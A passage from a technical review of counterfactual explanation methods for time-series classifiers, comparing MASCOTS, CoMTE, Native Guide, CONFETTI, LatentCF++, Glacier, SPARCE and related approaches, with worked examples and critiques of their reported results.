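A swap can also change other words, because shifting a segment can change the word of any window that contains it. For words of four symbols, consecutive windows start one segment apart, so each window overlaps with up to six others of the same length, as well as with windows of other lengths. Płudowski and colleagues, however, write that a swap alters only the two chosen patterns.

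These failures can make the explanation wrong. If MASCOTS reports that the prediction changed after inserting the word "medium, medium, medium, low", the finished series may not contain that word at that position. Encoding the finished series and reporting the words it contains would fix this. The failures don't affect validity, which MASCOTS checks on the edited series itself, and they don't accumulate unnoticed, since each iteration encodes the series again.

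### How often MASCOTS succeeds

Płudowski and colleagues tested MASCOTS on six univariate and four multivariate datasets, with InceptionTime as the classifier. Sparsity in the table is the share of values left unchanged, so higher is better.

| Data | Method | Validity | Sparsity | Average number of swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate | MASCOTS, λ = 0.1 | 44% | 0.71 | 3.0 |
| | MASCOTS, λ = 0 | 44% | 0.65 | 2.7 |
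| | M-CELS | 11% | 0.49 | – |
| | Glacier | 41% | 0.00 | – |
| Multivariate | MASCOTS, λ = 0.1 | 15% | 0.88 | 1.7 |
| | MASCOTS, λ = 0 | 18% | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| | M-CELS | 12% | 0.49 | – |

MASCOTS makes the sparsest edits of the three methods, but it fails to change the prediction for more than half of the univariate series and more than four fifths of the multivariate ones. The average number of swaps must leave out these failures, because the univariate average would be above 11 if every failed search had run to the limit of 20 swaps. Other studies report much higher validity for Glacier.

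The multivariate sparsity is also less impressive than it looks, because each swap edits one channel and three of the four datasets have six. In those three, rewriting an entire channel would still leave 83% of the values unchanged.

Płudowski and colleagues acknowledge the low validity on multivariate data and leave its cause to future work. One possible cause is that the surrogate imitates the classifier poorly. It agreed with InceptionTime on only 64% of the series in RacketSports, almost as few as in Cricket. But on the univariate datasets it agreed on 82% to 100%, and most searches still failed. A surrogate can match the classifier on real recordings and still mispredict how the classifier responds to edited ones. Misleading SHAP scores for replacement words and swaps that produce the wrong word may also contribute, but the experiments don't separate these causes.

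An isolation forest classified 98% of the series edited with λ = 0.1 as normal on both kinds of data. This is weak evidence of plausibility, because an isolation forest can easily miss the jumps that constant shifts create.

### A heartbeat explained in two swaps

The main advantage of MASCOTS is that it can state its edits in words. In one example, MultiRocket-Hydra labels a heartbeat from TwoLeadECG abnormal, with a probability of 0.78. MASCOTS changes the label in two steps:

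1. At points 10 to 25, it replaces high, medium, medium, low with high, high, medium, low. This raises the second quarter of the window and lowers the probability of "abnormal" to 0.74.
2. At points 30 to 37, it replaces high, high, medium, low with high, medium, low, low. This lowers the middle of the window, which widens a valley in the curve. The probability falls to 0.42, and the label changes to "normal".

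A doctor can read this alongside the plot and see that the width of the valley mattered. Glacier and M-CELS can't explain this classifier, because it has no gradients. Its standard version doesn't output probabilities either, so the experiment must have used a modified one. The stopping rule in MASCOTS requires only the label, though.

The first swap may be unnecessary. It lowered the probability by 0.04, while the second lowered it by 0.32. If the two effects add up, the second swap alone would have reduced the probability from 0.78 to 0.46, which is enough to change the label. Płudowski and colleagues explain that the first swap changed the SHAP scores, which led the search to the second. The first swap was therefore useful in the search, but it may not belong in the explanation. Undoing each swap in turn and running the classifier again would show which ones are needed to change the label.

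Płudowski and colleagues propose letting an expert choose among the suggested swaps at each step. The expert could also reject a change that makes no sense for a heartbeat, which neither the surrogate nor the isolation forest can reliably do.

### Using shapelets only to choose the place

Other methods insert complete patterns instead of calculating a shift. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Through Local Pattern Mining and Generative Models* (Bahri, 2026) describes methods that find the characteristic shapes of each class, remove those associated with the original prediction and insert those of the desired class.

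Time-CF generates the new pattern with a neural network, which is why Schlegel and Seidl class it as a hybrid method. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Shapelet-based Model-agnostic Counterfactual Local Explanations for Time Series Classification*, combine shapelets with TimeGAN, a pair of networks in which one produces artificial series and the other learns to tell them from real ones. The method works as follows:

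1. Extract shapelets from the training data and keep those that best separate the classes.
2. Train TimeGAN on all the training series except those in the original's class, and generate a set of artificial series.
3. For each shapelet of the original's class, note where it occurred in the training series it came from. Cut the same stretch out of every artificial series and paste it into the original.
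4. Keep the results that the classifier puts in another class, and return the one with the fewest changed time points.

The shapelets only determine where to edit, so Time-CF never has to turn a shapelet distance back into values. It edits x at the time steps where the shapelet occurred in another recording, rather than at the shapelet's closest match in x. This is reasonable for heartbeats that all start at the same moment, but less so for engine noise, where a pattern can occur anywhere.

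Huang and colleagues tested Time-CF on four datasets with four classifiers, including a random forest on catch22 features. Time-CF's counterfactuals had the smallest L1 distances on all four datasets. It found counterfactuals for most combinations of dataset and classifier, but did poorly on Wafer, where one class is much rarer than the other and TimeGAN may have had too few examples to learn from.

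The sparsity results are less convincing because the baseline, Native Guide, changed nearly every time point in these experiments but fewer than half in Refoyo and Luengo's experiments on ECG200 and FordA, two of the same datasets.

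## Substituting recorded data instead of inverting features

A method can avoid inverting features by building every edit from recorded data. It takes a training series from another class, copies some of its values into the original series, and runs the whole pipeline on the result. The pipeline only applies the feature map φ forwards, from series to features, so the method still works when φ counts words or ignores the order of the values.

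The earlier spike series (1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1) is in class A because its standard deviation is at least 1. Suppose the training data contain (2, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 2, 2), which is in class B because its standard deviation is 0.71. Copying only its fourth value into the spike series gives (1, 1, 1, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1), which has a standard deviation of 0.99, so the prediction changes to class B. The mean and maximum change too, but nobody has to choose values for them.

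*Counterfactual Transition Graphs* (2026) groups counterfactual methods by where their edits come from. Some change the original's values directly, some insert patterns from other series, and some return a recorded neighbour, possibly with slight changes. CoMTE, Native Guide and CONFETTI each copy from one recorded series, called the donor. CoMTE copies whole channels, Native Guide copies one stretch of time, and CONFETTI copies selected values within a stretch.

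### CoMTE: explaining supercomputer telemetry

Ates and colleagues developed CoMTE in 2020 for classifiers that monitor supercomputers. Monitoring software records metrics such as memory use and network traffic on each node, one of the computers that make up the machine. Each metric is a separate channel. Their example of a 45-second window has 199 channels, and the three supercomputer datasets in their experiments have between 563 and 839.

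One of the classifiers they explain computes 11 statistics from each channel (the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and five percentiles) and passes them to a random forest. The 839 channels give 9,229 features. The forest labels each window as healthy or as showing a problem such as a memory leak. It has 100 trees with more than 50,000 nodes in total.

Ates and colleagues argue against explaining a time-series classifier through the features computed from the series. For one window labelled "memory leak", SHAP returned 187 features with very similar scores. One was the 75th percentile of a memory counter, with a value of 5,127, but an engineer can't tell whether that is high or low. SHAP also varies the features independently, so it may test the classifier on combinations that no series could have, such as a 75th percentile below the median.

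They also argue against synthetic series. The hardware limits how high many counters can go and how fast they can change, and generated values may exceed these limits. A recorded channel is already within them. The donor also comes from a real run of the machine, so an administrator can look up its logs.

### Swapping channels

CoMTE treats the original x and the donor x_dist as tables with one row per channel. It builds the counterfactual as follows:

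x' = (I − A)x + A · x_dist

I is the identity matrix, and A is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each channel to replace and a 0 for each channel to keep. Each diagonal entry stands for a whole channel, although *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* describes A as selecting time points.

Suppose a window with three channels has the label "memory leak", and the donor is a healthy window. With A = diag(1, 1, 0), the first two channels come from the donor:

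| Channel | Original x | Donor x_dist | Entry in A | Counterfactual x' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free memory | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 8, 8, 7, 8 | 1 | 8, 8, 7, 8 |
| Memory allocations | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 2, 1 |
| Network traffic | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 3 | 0 | 1, 2, 1, 2 |

The pipeline then computes its statistics from x'. The mean of free memory rises from 5 to 7.75, and the minimum, percentiles and other statistics change too. All 11 are computed from the same recorded channel, so they are consistent with one another. If a pipeline processes each channel separately, CoMTE in effect swaps whole blocks of features, and each swap corresponds to a series.

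A greedy search can find A. Suppose the probability of "healthy" is 0.10 for the original and 0.98 for the donor.

1. The search tries each channel alone. Replacing free memory raises the probability to 0.40, memory allocations to 0.55 and network traffic to 0.12. It keeps the second swap.
2. It tries each remaining channel together with memory allocations. Adding free memory gives 0.96, and adding network traffic gives 0.56. It keeps free memory.
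3. The probability has passed the target of 0.95, so the search stops.

The first swap changed the label and the second only raised the confidence, so a reader who wants the smallest change that flips the prediction needs just the first.

With 839 channels, a greedy search for three swaps runs the classifier 2,514 times for each donor. CoMTE therefore also has a faster search, which starts from a random set of channels and adds or removes one at a time, keeping a change if it does not increase this loss:

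max(0, 0.95 − P(target | x'))² + λ · max(0, k − 3)

Here k is the number of channels replaced. Ates and colleagues chose 0.95 by experiment and three channels because of research on how many causes people want in an explanation. The loss is the same for all sets of three or fewer channels that reach 0.95. In the example, replacing all three channels also has a loss of zero, so the fast search may include network traffic unnecessarily. A final step removes channels that have no effect on the probability, but it would keep network traffic, which has a small effect.

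### Choosing the donor

CoMTE uses as donors the training series nearest to x that belong to the requested class and that the classifier labels correctly. It searches for the best A for each donor and returns the result with the lowest loss. A close donor should need fewer swaps. If the original and the donor come from runs of different programs, many channels will differ for reasons unrelated to the memory leak.

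Each explanation uses only one donor. Ates, Aksar and colleagues give three reasons in *Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series*, the conference version of the work: there are fewer combinations to search, users have only one run's logs to consult, and a solution always exists, because replacing every channel produces the donor. Replacing every channel guarantees a change of label but not the target probability of 0.95. Substituting channels from a donor that the classifier labels correctly with a probability of 0.6 may never reach that target.

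### What the experiments found

For one memory leak, CoMTE replaced two channels. The first counts memory allocations per second, which a leak would affect. The second counts successful allocations of large blocks of memory. These allocations fail when free memory is broken into small pieces, so a leak need not produce successful ones. Ates and colleagues concluded that their training data contained too few runs with fragmented memory, probably because the test programs were all short. Most of CoMTE's explanations had fewer than three channels, although difficult cases needed up to ten.

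The faithfulness test used simple classifiers that relied on only a few known channels, with five on two of the datasets, eight on a third and nine on the fourth. Precision was the share of channels in the explanation that the classifier used, and recall was the share of used channels that appeared in the explanation. CoMTE and SHAP had a precision of 1.0 on all four datasets. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's output around one example, had lower precision on two of them.

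CoMTE's precision is less impressive than it sounds, because replacing a channel that the classifier ignores can't change the probability. The greedy search gains nothing by choosing such a channel, and the fast search removes it at the end. Recall was roughly half or less, which Ates and colleagues explain by noting that not every channel matters to every decision. Recall also stays low because the search stops as soon as it reaches the target.

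To test robustness, they compared each window's explanation with those of its nearest neighbours in the training data. They divided the difference between two explanations by the distance between the windows and kept the largest ratio. For example, if two windows are 0.5 apart and their explanations share one channel but differ in another, the ratio is √2 / 0.5, or about 2.8. CoMTE had lower average ratios than SHAP, LIME and random choice, so its explanations were the most stable, but the paper presents these results in a chart without exact figures. A method that always named the same three channels would score a perfect zero, so this test is useful only alongside the one for faithfulness.

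They also checked whether an explanation of one error applied to others. For windows that the forest had misclassified, they found the swaps that would correct each one and applied the same swaps to other windows with the same true and predicted labels. This corrected over 40% of them on average across six pairs of labels, with rates from 13% to 100%. Without the pair at 100%, the average would be 32%.

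### Native Guide: pasting one stretch of time

CoMTE can't make a partial edit to a series with only one channel. Native Guide, which Delaney and colleagues also introduced in 2020, copies a stretch of time instead:

1. Find the nearest unlike neighbour of x.
2. Compute a weight for each time point of the neighbour, showing how much it contributed to the neighbour's class.
3. Find the short contiguous stretch with the largest total weight.
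4. Copy that stretch into x at the same time points and run the classifier.
5. If the prediction hasn't changed, repeat steps 3 and 4 with a longer stretch.

Suppose the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The two-point stretch with the highest total weight covers the third and fourth points, which sum to 1.6. If copying it isn't enough, the best three-point stretch adds the fifth point, for a total of 1.9. In the worst case, the stretch grows to cover the whole series and the method returns the neighbour itself.

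The weights come from a class activation map. A fully convolutional network averages each kernel's responses over time, then computes each class score as a weighted sum of these averages, with separate weights for each class. Applying a class's weights to the responses at each time point, without averaging, gives that point's contribution to the class score. For classifiers without this structure, Delaney and colleagues suggest SHAP.

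The example from the Coffee dataset is easy to interpret because the copied stretch covers wavelengths that carry information about caffeine content, which is lower in Arabica beans than in Robusta. An expert could check this against known chemistry.

In tests on five datasets, Native Guide's counterfactuals were significantly closer to the original series than the unaltered neighbours were, by L1 and L2 distance. Because Native Guide copies values from the neighbour, as Multi-SpaCE does, its counterfactuals cannot be further from the original than the neighbour is by L1, L2 or L∞. Counterfactuals from the Wachter search contained spikes, which made them consistently further from the originals than the neighbours were by L∞.

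Delaney and colleagues also used four outlier tests on each dataset to compare the two methods. Native Guide produced fewer outliers in 18 of the 20 comparisons, the same number in one and more in one. But a one-class support vector machine classed half of Native Guide's counterfactuals for CBF as outliers.

### CONFETTI: selecting values within a window

Replacing a whole channel, or the same stretch in every channel, often changes parts of the series that didn't need to change, as *TriShGAN* points out. CONFETTI starts with such a stretch and then looks for a smaller edit inside it. Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification*, describe four stages:

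1. Find the nearest series that the classifier puts in another class with a probability of at least θ. If there is none, stop without an answer.
2. Use the donor's class activation map to find its most influential window, starting with two time points.
3. Copy that window into x in every channel, and lengthen it until the probability of the donor's class reaches θ.
4. Within the window, search for better combinations of original and donor values, choosing separately for each time point in each channel. Repeat this with windows of other lengths.

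The last stage of CONFETTI uses a genetic algorithm with three objectives: a high probability for the donor's class, few changed values and a small distance from x. It accepts only candidates whose probability for that class is at least θ. The search resembles the mask search in Multi-SpaCE, but CONFETTI restricts the mask to an influential window and does not try to keep the number of segments low.

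CONFETTI returns all the candidates and recommends one using a weight α between 0 and 1. It should recommend the candidate with the highest score, calculated as α times its confidence plus (1 − α) times the share of its values left unchanged. The paper's formula uses the share changed instead, which would reward larger edits, but the results fit the share unchanged. With α = 0.5, a candidate with a confidence of 0.60 and 92% of its values unchanged scores 0.76. One with a confidence of 0.90 and 80% unchanged scores 0.85, so CONFETTI would recommend the second.

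The comparison covers seven multivariate datasets with 2 to 24 channels. The table shows averages for a fully convolutional network. Confidence here is 1 minus the probability of the original class.

| Method | Validity | Confidence | Share of values unchanged | L1 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 93% | 0.86 | 0.54 | 284 | 341 |
| SETS | 77% | 0.76 | 0.02 | 924 | 84 |
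| TSEvo | 80% | 0.80 | 0.01 | 955 | 8,625 |
| CONFETTI, θ = 0.51, α = 0 | 100% | 0.59 | 0.88 | 100 | 204 |
| CONFETTI, θ = 0.51, α = 0.5 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.85 | 112 | 200 |
| CONFETTI, θ = 0.95, α = 0.5 | 100% | 0.97 | 0.81 | 146 | 224 |

CONFETTI did best on validity, sparsity and distance, and with the stricter threshold it also had the highest confidence. Raising θ from 0.51 to 0.95 increased the average confidence from 0.69 to 0.97, while the share of unchanged values fell by only four percentage points. The L1 distance rose by 31% on this network and by 15% on a ResNet.

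CoMTE's validity of 93% is surprising, because replacing every channel should always change the label. The comparison used the fast search with a limit of 100 iterations, so some searches probably ended too early. Paredes Cetina and colleagues write in the conference version that, to their knowledge, CONFETTI is the first multi-objective method for multivariate series. But Multi-SpaCE came out earlier in 2025, and the experiments don't compare the two mask searches.

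The plausibility scores don't distinguish between the methods, because every method scored 0.99. The score depends on how many of a counterfactual's five nearest recorded series share its predicted class. The printed formula subtracts the share of matching neighbours from 1, so 0.99 would mean almost none match. The paper treats high scores as good, so the formula presumably should subtract the share that don't match.

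CONFETTI can also run without a class activation map, by starting from a window half as long as the series. This raised the average L1 distance from 107 to 145 on the fully convolutional network and from 111 to 168 on the ResNet. It also slowed the search, but had no significant effect on validity or sparsity. Because the map is optional, the method could explain hybrid ensembles, although the experiments tested only the two networks. For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, the confidence objective would give all valid candidates the same score.

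### Jumps at the seams

Copying a stretch from one recording into another can create a jump at each end that neither recording contains, as in the earlier oven example. A classifier that uses the largest difference between neighbouring values might then change its prediction because of the jump, while the reader attributes the new prediction to the shape of the copied stretch.

Schlegel and Seidl rate instance-based methods highly for temporal coherence because these methods copy real patterns, but that reasoning holds only within each copied stretch, not at the joins where copied values meet original ones. CoMTE creates no joins in time because it replaces whole channels. Native Guide creates at most two. CONFETTI can create many because each value in the window can come from either recording, and the CONFETTI paper doesn't report how many separate segments the method changes.

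To test whether the new prediction depends on the jumps at the ends of the copied stretch, one could shift the stretch so that its ends meet the original series, then run the classifier again. If the prediction stays the same, the jumps weren't needed for it. If it changes, either the jumps or the level of the stretch may have mattered.

IMFACT avoids cuts by swapping oscillations that run through the whole series. However, it handles only one channel, and Schlegel and colleagues note that extending it to several would require a reliable way to match oscillations across channels.

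### Channels that don't belong together

CoMTE's swaps use real recordings but can combine channels that could never occur together. For example, CoMTE might copy a high processor load from the donor but keep the original's power consumption, which was low because the processor was idle. Ates and colleagues criticise SHAP and LIME for treating related features as independent, but CoMTE does the same with related channels.

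With a single donor, all the copied channels come from one run and all the others from another, so conflicts can arise only between these two groups. Copying every channel over the same stretch of time, as Multi-SpaCE's shared mask does, keeps the channels consistent at each moment but creates seams where the copied stretch begins and ends.

Ates and colleagues' results suggest that a classifier can sometimes prevent such conflicts. They used CoMTE to explain why an autoencoder had labelled a run with a network problem as healthy, and it had to replace six related network metrics to change the label. Some of these metrics count packets and others count flits, the smaller units that make up a packet. Replacing the packet metrics without the flit metrics did not change the label. They concluded that the autoencoder had learned that these metrics rise and fall together.

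This is only one example, and it depends on the classifier. A logistic regression on separate statistics for each channel adds up their contributions, so it can't detect when two channels are inconsistent. An anomaly detector might label the window anomalous for that inconsistency alone, which would make the explanation misleading. Schlegel and Seidl observe that most methods rely on the classifier to penalise unrealistic combinations of channels and have no explicit safeguard.

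*Anomaly Attribution of Multivariate Time Series using Counterfactual Reasoning* (2021) replaces some of the channels during an anomaly with values from a multivariate normal distribution, which models the channels and neighbouring time steps together. This accounts for relationships between channels and makes the replacement more consistent with its surroundings, but the new values come from a model, not a recording.

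### When there is no close donor

Substitution is limited by the available recordings. In a dataset as small as Chinatown, even the nearest unlike neighbour may differ from the original in ways unrelated to the class. Schlegel and Seidl add that relying on neighbours favours common patterns and can miss rare but valid alternatives. If a small change in one wave would flip the prediction but no donor contains that change, these methods can't find it.

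CoMTE tries several donors to find the smallest edit, and Delaney and colleagues use the second-nearest neighbour to produce an alternative explanation. Neither approach helps if every available donor is far from the series being explained.

### Showing the recordings without editing them

Another option is to show the unedited original beside contrasting examples. Jalali, Rauber and Lampert did this for a neural network that classifies turbofans, a type of jet engine, as healthy or unhealthy, in work first published as *Explaining Binary Time-Series Classification with Counterfactuals in an Industrial Use Case* (2023). Their data cover 218 engines that start healthy and develop artificial faults until they break down.

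One method groups the series into clusters by DTW distance. For each test series, it finds the closest cluster of the opposite class and plots the cluster's centre with all its members. The centre summarises the cluster and may not be a recorded series, but the members are all recorded, so an engineer can see how much healthy engines vary.

Alongside these plots, they use small decision trees to find thresholds that separate healthy from unhealthy series on simple features such as the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. The most influential features were the mean values at the start and end of the signal. Nobody has to turn a threshold back into a series, because the plots already contain recordings from the other side of it.

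The plot shows an unaltered neighbour, so it doesn't isolate the difference that would change the prediction. The thresholds are meant to identify that difference, but they come from surrogate trees, so an engineer would still need to check that the trees give the same prediction as the network for the engine in question.

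## Learned decoders: searching among codes that a network can turn into series

An autoencoder learns an encoder E, which maps a series x to a code of learned features z = E(x), and a decoder D, which maps codes back to series. A counterfactual search can edit the code and decode the result. This avoids the problem of an empty preimage, because D produces a series for every code.

However, the decoder, like the invertible representations, doesn't invert the classifier's own features. For a pipeline, the search varies z and computes g(φ(D(z))), so an engineer still can't edit one of the pipeline's statistics directly.

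Suppose a very small autoencoder is trained on heartbeats that are all roughly multiples of the shape (0, 1, 0.5, 0). Its code for a heartbeat is the multiple that fits best, and its decoder multiplies the shape by that code. The heartbeat (0.1, 2, 0.8, −0.1) has the code 1.92, which decodes to (0, 1.92, 0.96, 0). If the classifier labels a heartbeat abnormal when its peak is above 1.5, lowering the code to 1.4 gives the counterfactual (0, 1.4, 0.7, 0), which the classifier labels normal.

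### LatentCF++

LatentCF++, from 2021, carries out this search by gradient descent:

1. Encode x to get the starting code z.
2. Decode z and run the classifier on the decoded series.
3. Compute the loss (P(target | D(z)) − τ)², where τ is the decision threshold, set to 0.5.
4. Use the gradient of the loss to adjust z, and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when the target probability reaches τ, the loss is negligible or the iterations run out, and return D(z).

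The loss has no term for the distance from x, so the result stays near x only because the search starts from x's code and stops at the class boundary.

The experiments covered 40 two-class UCR datasets. With convolutional networks as classifier and autoencoder, 99.2% of the counterfactuals from LatentCF++ were valid. LatentCF, an earlier image method that also searches among codes, reached less than 20% with the same networks, as did plain gradient descent on the series itself. The improvement over LatentCF must therefore come from the two things that LatentCF++ changed, the stopping rule and the optimiser (now Adam, which adapts the step size for each entry of the code).

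Most of these counterfactuals only just crossed the decision threshold, and the average target probability was only 0.017 above it. This counted as a success because counterfactuals closer to the boundary scored better in the evaluation.

On the 20 datasets with more than 500 series, LatentCF++ counterfactuals had an average L2 distance of 0.39 from the original, against 0.29 for the shapelet tweaks of Karlsson and colleagues. But the tweaks explained a shapelet forest and LatentCF++ explained a neural network, so the two distances partly reflect where each classifier's decision boundary lies. A version of LatentCF++ built on LSTMs, networks that read a series one step at a time, had an average distance of 2.54, and its autoencoder had the highest reconstruction error on most datasets. Distance in this kind of search therefore depends heavily on how well the decoder reproduces series, which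 is unrelated to how the classifier reaches its decision.

### Glacier: protecting parts of the series

Glacier is the 2024 successor, which Wang et al. describe as a development of the 2021 work. It adds a distance term with a separate weight for each time point. tscf-eval writes the loss as

w · prediction loss + (1 − w) · weighted distance from x

A time point with weight 0 can change freely, and a change at a point with weight 1 adds to the loss. Wang et al. set w to 0.5 and compared four ways of choosing the weights:

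- The unconstrained version sets every weight to 0, which leaves only the prediction loss, as in LatentCF++.
- The uniform version discourages changes everywhere.
- The example-specific version uses a saliency method to favour changes at certain points of the series in question.
- The global version favours the same points in every test series.

tscf-eval's code shows how example-specific weights can work. It cuts the series into up to 11 segments and makes 100 copies, in each of which every segment has a 50% chance of being replaced by a steady background oscillation. It then fits a linear model that predicts the probability of the current class from which segments remain. The quarter of the segments with the lowest coefficients get weight 0, and the rest get weight 1.

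The segments with the lowest coefficients support the current class least. If the classifier labels a heartbeat abnormal because of a deep wave, this rule protects the wave and lets the search change other parts. A doctor who assumed that the changed part had caused the diagnosis would be examining the wrong part of the heartbeat.

The weights also only penalize changes, and a decoder limits what they can do. In the small example, one code controls both the second and third values, so no code decodes to a series in which only the second changes. Protecting the third value while leaving the second free therefore can't produce that counterfactual.

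Wang et al. tested Glacier on a network that combines convolution and an LSTM, using 50 test series from each dataset. They ran the search with a convolutional autoencoder, with an LSTM autoencoder and directly on the series. Later studies disagree about Glacier's validity. Wang et al. also report smaller distances and fewer changed points than for Native Guide, shapelet tweaking and a nearest-neighbour method, but Refoyo and Luengo found that Glacier changed every time point, so the lower count probably depends on ignoring very small changes.

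Glacier is described as model-agnostic, but in its original form it takes gradients through the classifier, so it suits neural networks. tscf-eval instead estimates the gradients from the classifier's outputs, but its code includes a warning that this may not work well for tree-based classifiers, whose probabilities change in jumps.

### Why nearly every point changes

In the small example, the search moved the code from 1.92 to 1.4, which lowers two of the four decoded values and leaves the other two at 0. Yet all four values of the counterfactual differ from the original:

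| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original x | 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Decoded without any edit | 0 | 1.92 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Decoded after the edit | 0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Original plus the change in the decoded series | 0.1 | 1.48 | 0.54 | −0.1 |

The first and last points changed because the autoencoder can't represent them. Real autoencoders have the same difficulty with noise and small details specific to one recording. The decoded series is smoother or slightly displaced almost everywhere, so sparsity in time points is lost before the search begins.

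Reconstruction alone can flip the prediction. If the classifier's threshold were 1.95 instead of 1.5, it would label the original, which peaks at 2, abnormal and the reconstruction, which peaks at 1.92, normal. LatentCF++ would stop immediately and return a series whose only changes are reconstruction errors. Classifying the reconstruction D(E(x)) before the search would reveal such cases, and a study could report how often they occur.

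The last row of the table shows a possible repair, which adds only the difference between the two decoded series to the original. This leaves the first and last points unchanged. But the repaired series needs its own check. If the search had stopped at a code of 1.45, the repaired peak would have been 1.53 and the heartbeat would still have been abnormal.

Whether losing sparsity matters depends on what the explanation is for. Seifi and colleagues conclude from their human study that plausibility and ease of interpretation matter more than sparsity alone. But if every point in the series changes, a doctor can't tell which changes affected the classifier's output and which the decoder merely introduced.

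### A plausibility score that favours decoded series

Decoded series tend to score well for plausibility, but the score is weak evidence of it when it comes from an autoencoder, as it did for Glacier in the ConceptCF comparison. In the small example, every series the decoder can produce has a reconstruction error of zero, including the counterfactual (0, 1.4, 0.7, 0), whereas the original heartbeat, a real recording, has an error of 0.23.

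Any output of the decoder is more plausible by this score than the recording it is meant to imitate. A non-linear autoencoder won't always reproduce its own outputs perfectly, but the score is still biased towards them.

A second autoencoder with different starting weights would only partly solve the problem, because two such networks trained on the same data probably drop similar details. Another check is to score the unedited reconstructions D(E(x)). If they score better than the recordings, the improvement comes from the decoder, not the search.

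### SPARCE: a network that can output exact zeros

Lang, Ilg and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sparse Counterfactual Explanations For Multivariate Time Series*, avoid the loss of detail by having a network generate the change instead of the whole series. Their method, SPARCE, trains a generator that takes the series x and outputs a change δ for every time point in each channel. The counterfactual is x + δ, so the original value remains wherever δ is zero.

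An ordinary network almost never outputs exactly zero. SPARCE's last layer therefore computes two numbers, a and b, for every entry and combines them:

δ = max(0, a) − max(0, b)

If a = 0.3 and b = −1, the value rises by 0.3. If a = −0.2 and b = 0.5, it falls by 0.5. If both are negative, the change is exactly zero, and it stays zero when a and b are adjusted slightly. Because a whole range of inputs now gives zero, training can reach it easily.

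As in TimeGAN, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated series from recordings. The generator's five-term loss rewards fooling the discriminator and reaching the target class, and penalises the total change (L1), the number of changed values (L0) and abrupt differences between the changes at consecutive time steps. Lang and colleagues say that the discriminator's real examples are recordings of the target class, but their printed formula uses the original series instead. The description makes more sense, because the formula would train the generator to imitate the original class rather than the target class.

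SPARCE was tested on three datasets. Catching contains the arm movements of people catching a ball, some of whom are healthy and some of whom have autism or spinocerebellar ataxia, a disease that impairs coordination. MotionSense contains smartphone recordings of walking, jogging and climbing stairs. Moving Box is an artificial dataset in which a known block of values determines the class. CounteRGAN, the closest competitor, also generates changes but has no sparsity layer. Classification error is the distance between the classifier's output and the target. Lower is better in every column.

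| Dataset | Method | Classification error | Average change per value (L1) | Share of values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching | CounteRGAN | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| | SPARCE | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MotionSense | CounteRGAN | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| | SPARCE | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Moving Box | CounteRGAN | 0.01 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| | SPARCE | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

SPARCE makes fewer but larger changes than CounteRGAN. On MotionSense, it shifts the values it changes by about 1.0 on average, three times as much as CounteRGAN does, yet its total change is smaller. On Moving Box, its changes also overlap more with the block that determines the class.

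Most of the sparsity in SPARCE comes from the layer, not from the penalty on the number of changes. Without the penalties on count and abruptness, SPARCE still changed only 32% of the values on Catching, 22% on MotionSense and 26% on Moving Box. This is expected, because a count has no useful gradient.

The results depend on the target class. For Catching, the table shows results for edits towards "healthy". Edits towards "ataxia" changed 47% of the values and had a higher error of 0.11.

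With movement data, one can also check whether a counterfactual is physically plausible. If an edit moves the elbow but leaves the shoulder and wrist where they were, the arm may no longer have the right proportions. SPARCE kept the distances between body parts closer to those in the recordings than competing methods did. Lang and colleagues note that a full check would also have to examine joint angles. No term in the loss enforces correct distances or angles, so the network has learned them only to the extent that the discriminator detected errors in them.

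### CELT: codes arranged by class

LatentCF++ uses whatever arrangement of codes the autoencoder learns, and its search stops at the boundary between classes. If normal heartbeats have codes near 0.8 and abnormal ones have codes near −0.8, that boundary may lie around 0, where the decoder had no training examples. The search would then end where the decoder's output is least reliable.

Yamaguchi, Kaji and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Structure for Time Series Classification*, approach this by shaping the codes in advance. Their method, CELT, has two phases:

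1. In the development phase, CELT learns a latent space in which the codes of the desired class form clusters and all other codes lie further away. It also builds the space so that an edit can affect one segment of time without changing the rest.
2. In the deployment phase, it takes a new series and edits as few of these segments as possible to obtain the desired class, using the clusters as a guide.

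The clusters give the search a direction that doesn't depend on the classifier's gradient, so CELT can explain classifiers that have none, such as pipelines that end in decision trees. It also handles one-class classifiers, which learn only from normal recordings and flag whatever differs from them. Such classifiers are common in machine monitoring, where faults are too rare to provide a training class. A method that pastes in part of a series from the other class may have nothing to paste when the alarm is false and the machine's faults were never recorded.

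Editing whole segments also makes sparsity easier to achieve. If a heartbeat has ten segments, there are only 1,023 non-empty sets of segments to try. The smallest set that changes the classifier's output does not necessarily change the fewest time points, because editing only part of a segment might have been enough.

Yamaguchi and colleagues report that CELT is effective on UCR datasets. The policy-learning study published later that year did not include CELT among its four baselines, so the two newest ways of using a latent space have still not been compared directly. GenFacts, by Seifi and colleagues, also trains its autoencoder to separate the classes. It starts its search from a prototype, a typical example, so that the search begins in a region well covered by the decoder's training data.

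### Policy learning: proposing the code in one step

All the searches described so far start afresh for each series. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* instead trains a network, called the actor, to propose the edited code directly. The actor receives the code of x, the classifier's current prediction and the requested class. Training repeats these steps:

1. The actor proposes a code, and the program adds some random noise to it so that training explores alternatives.
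2. The decoder turns the code into a series, and the classifier labels it. The reward is 1 if the label is the requested one and 0 otherwise.
3. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward from the situation and the proposed code.
4. The actor's weights change so that the critic predicts a higher reward and the decoded series stays closer to x.

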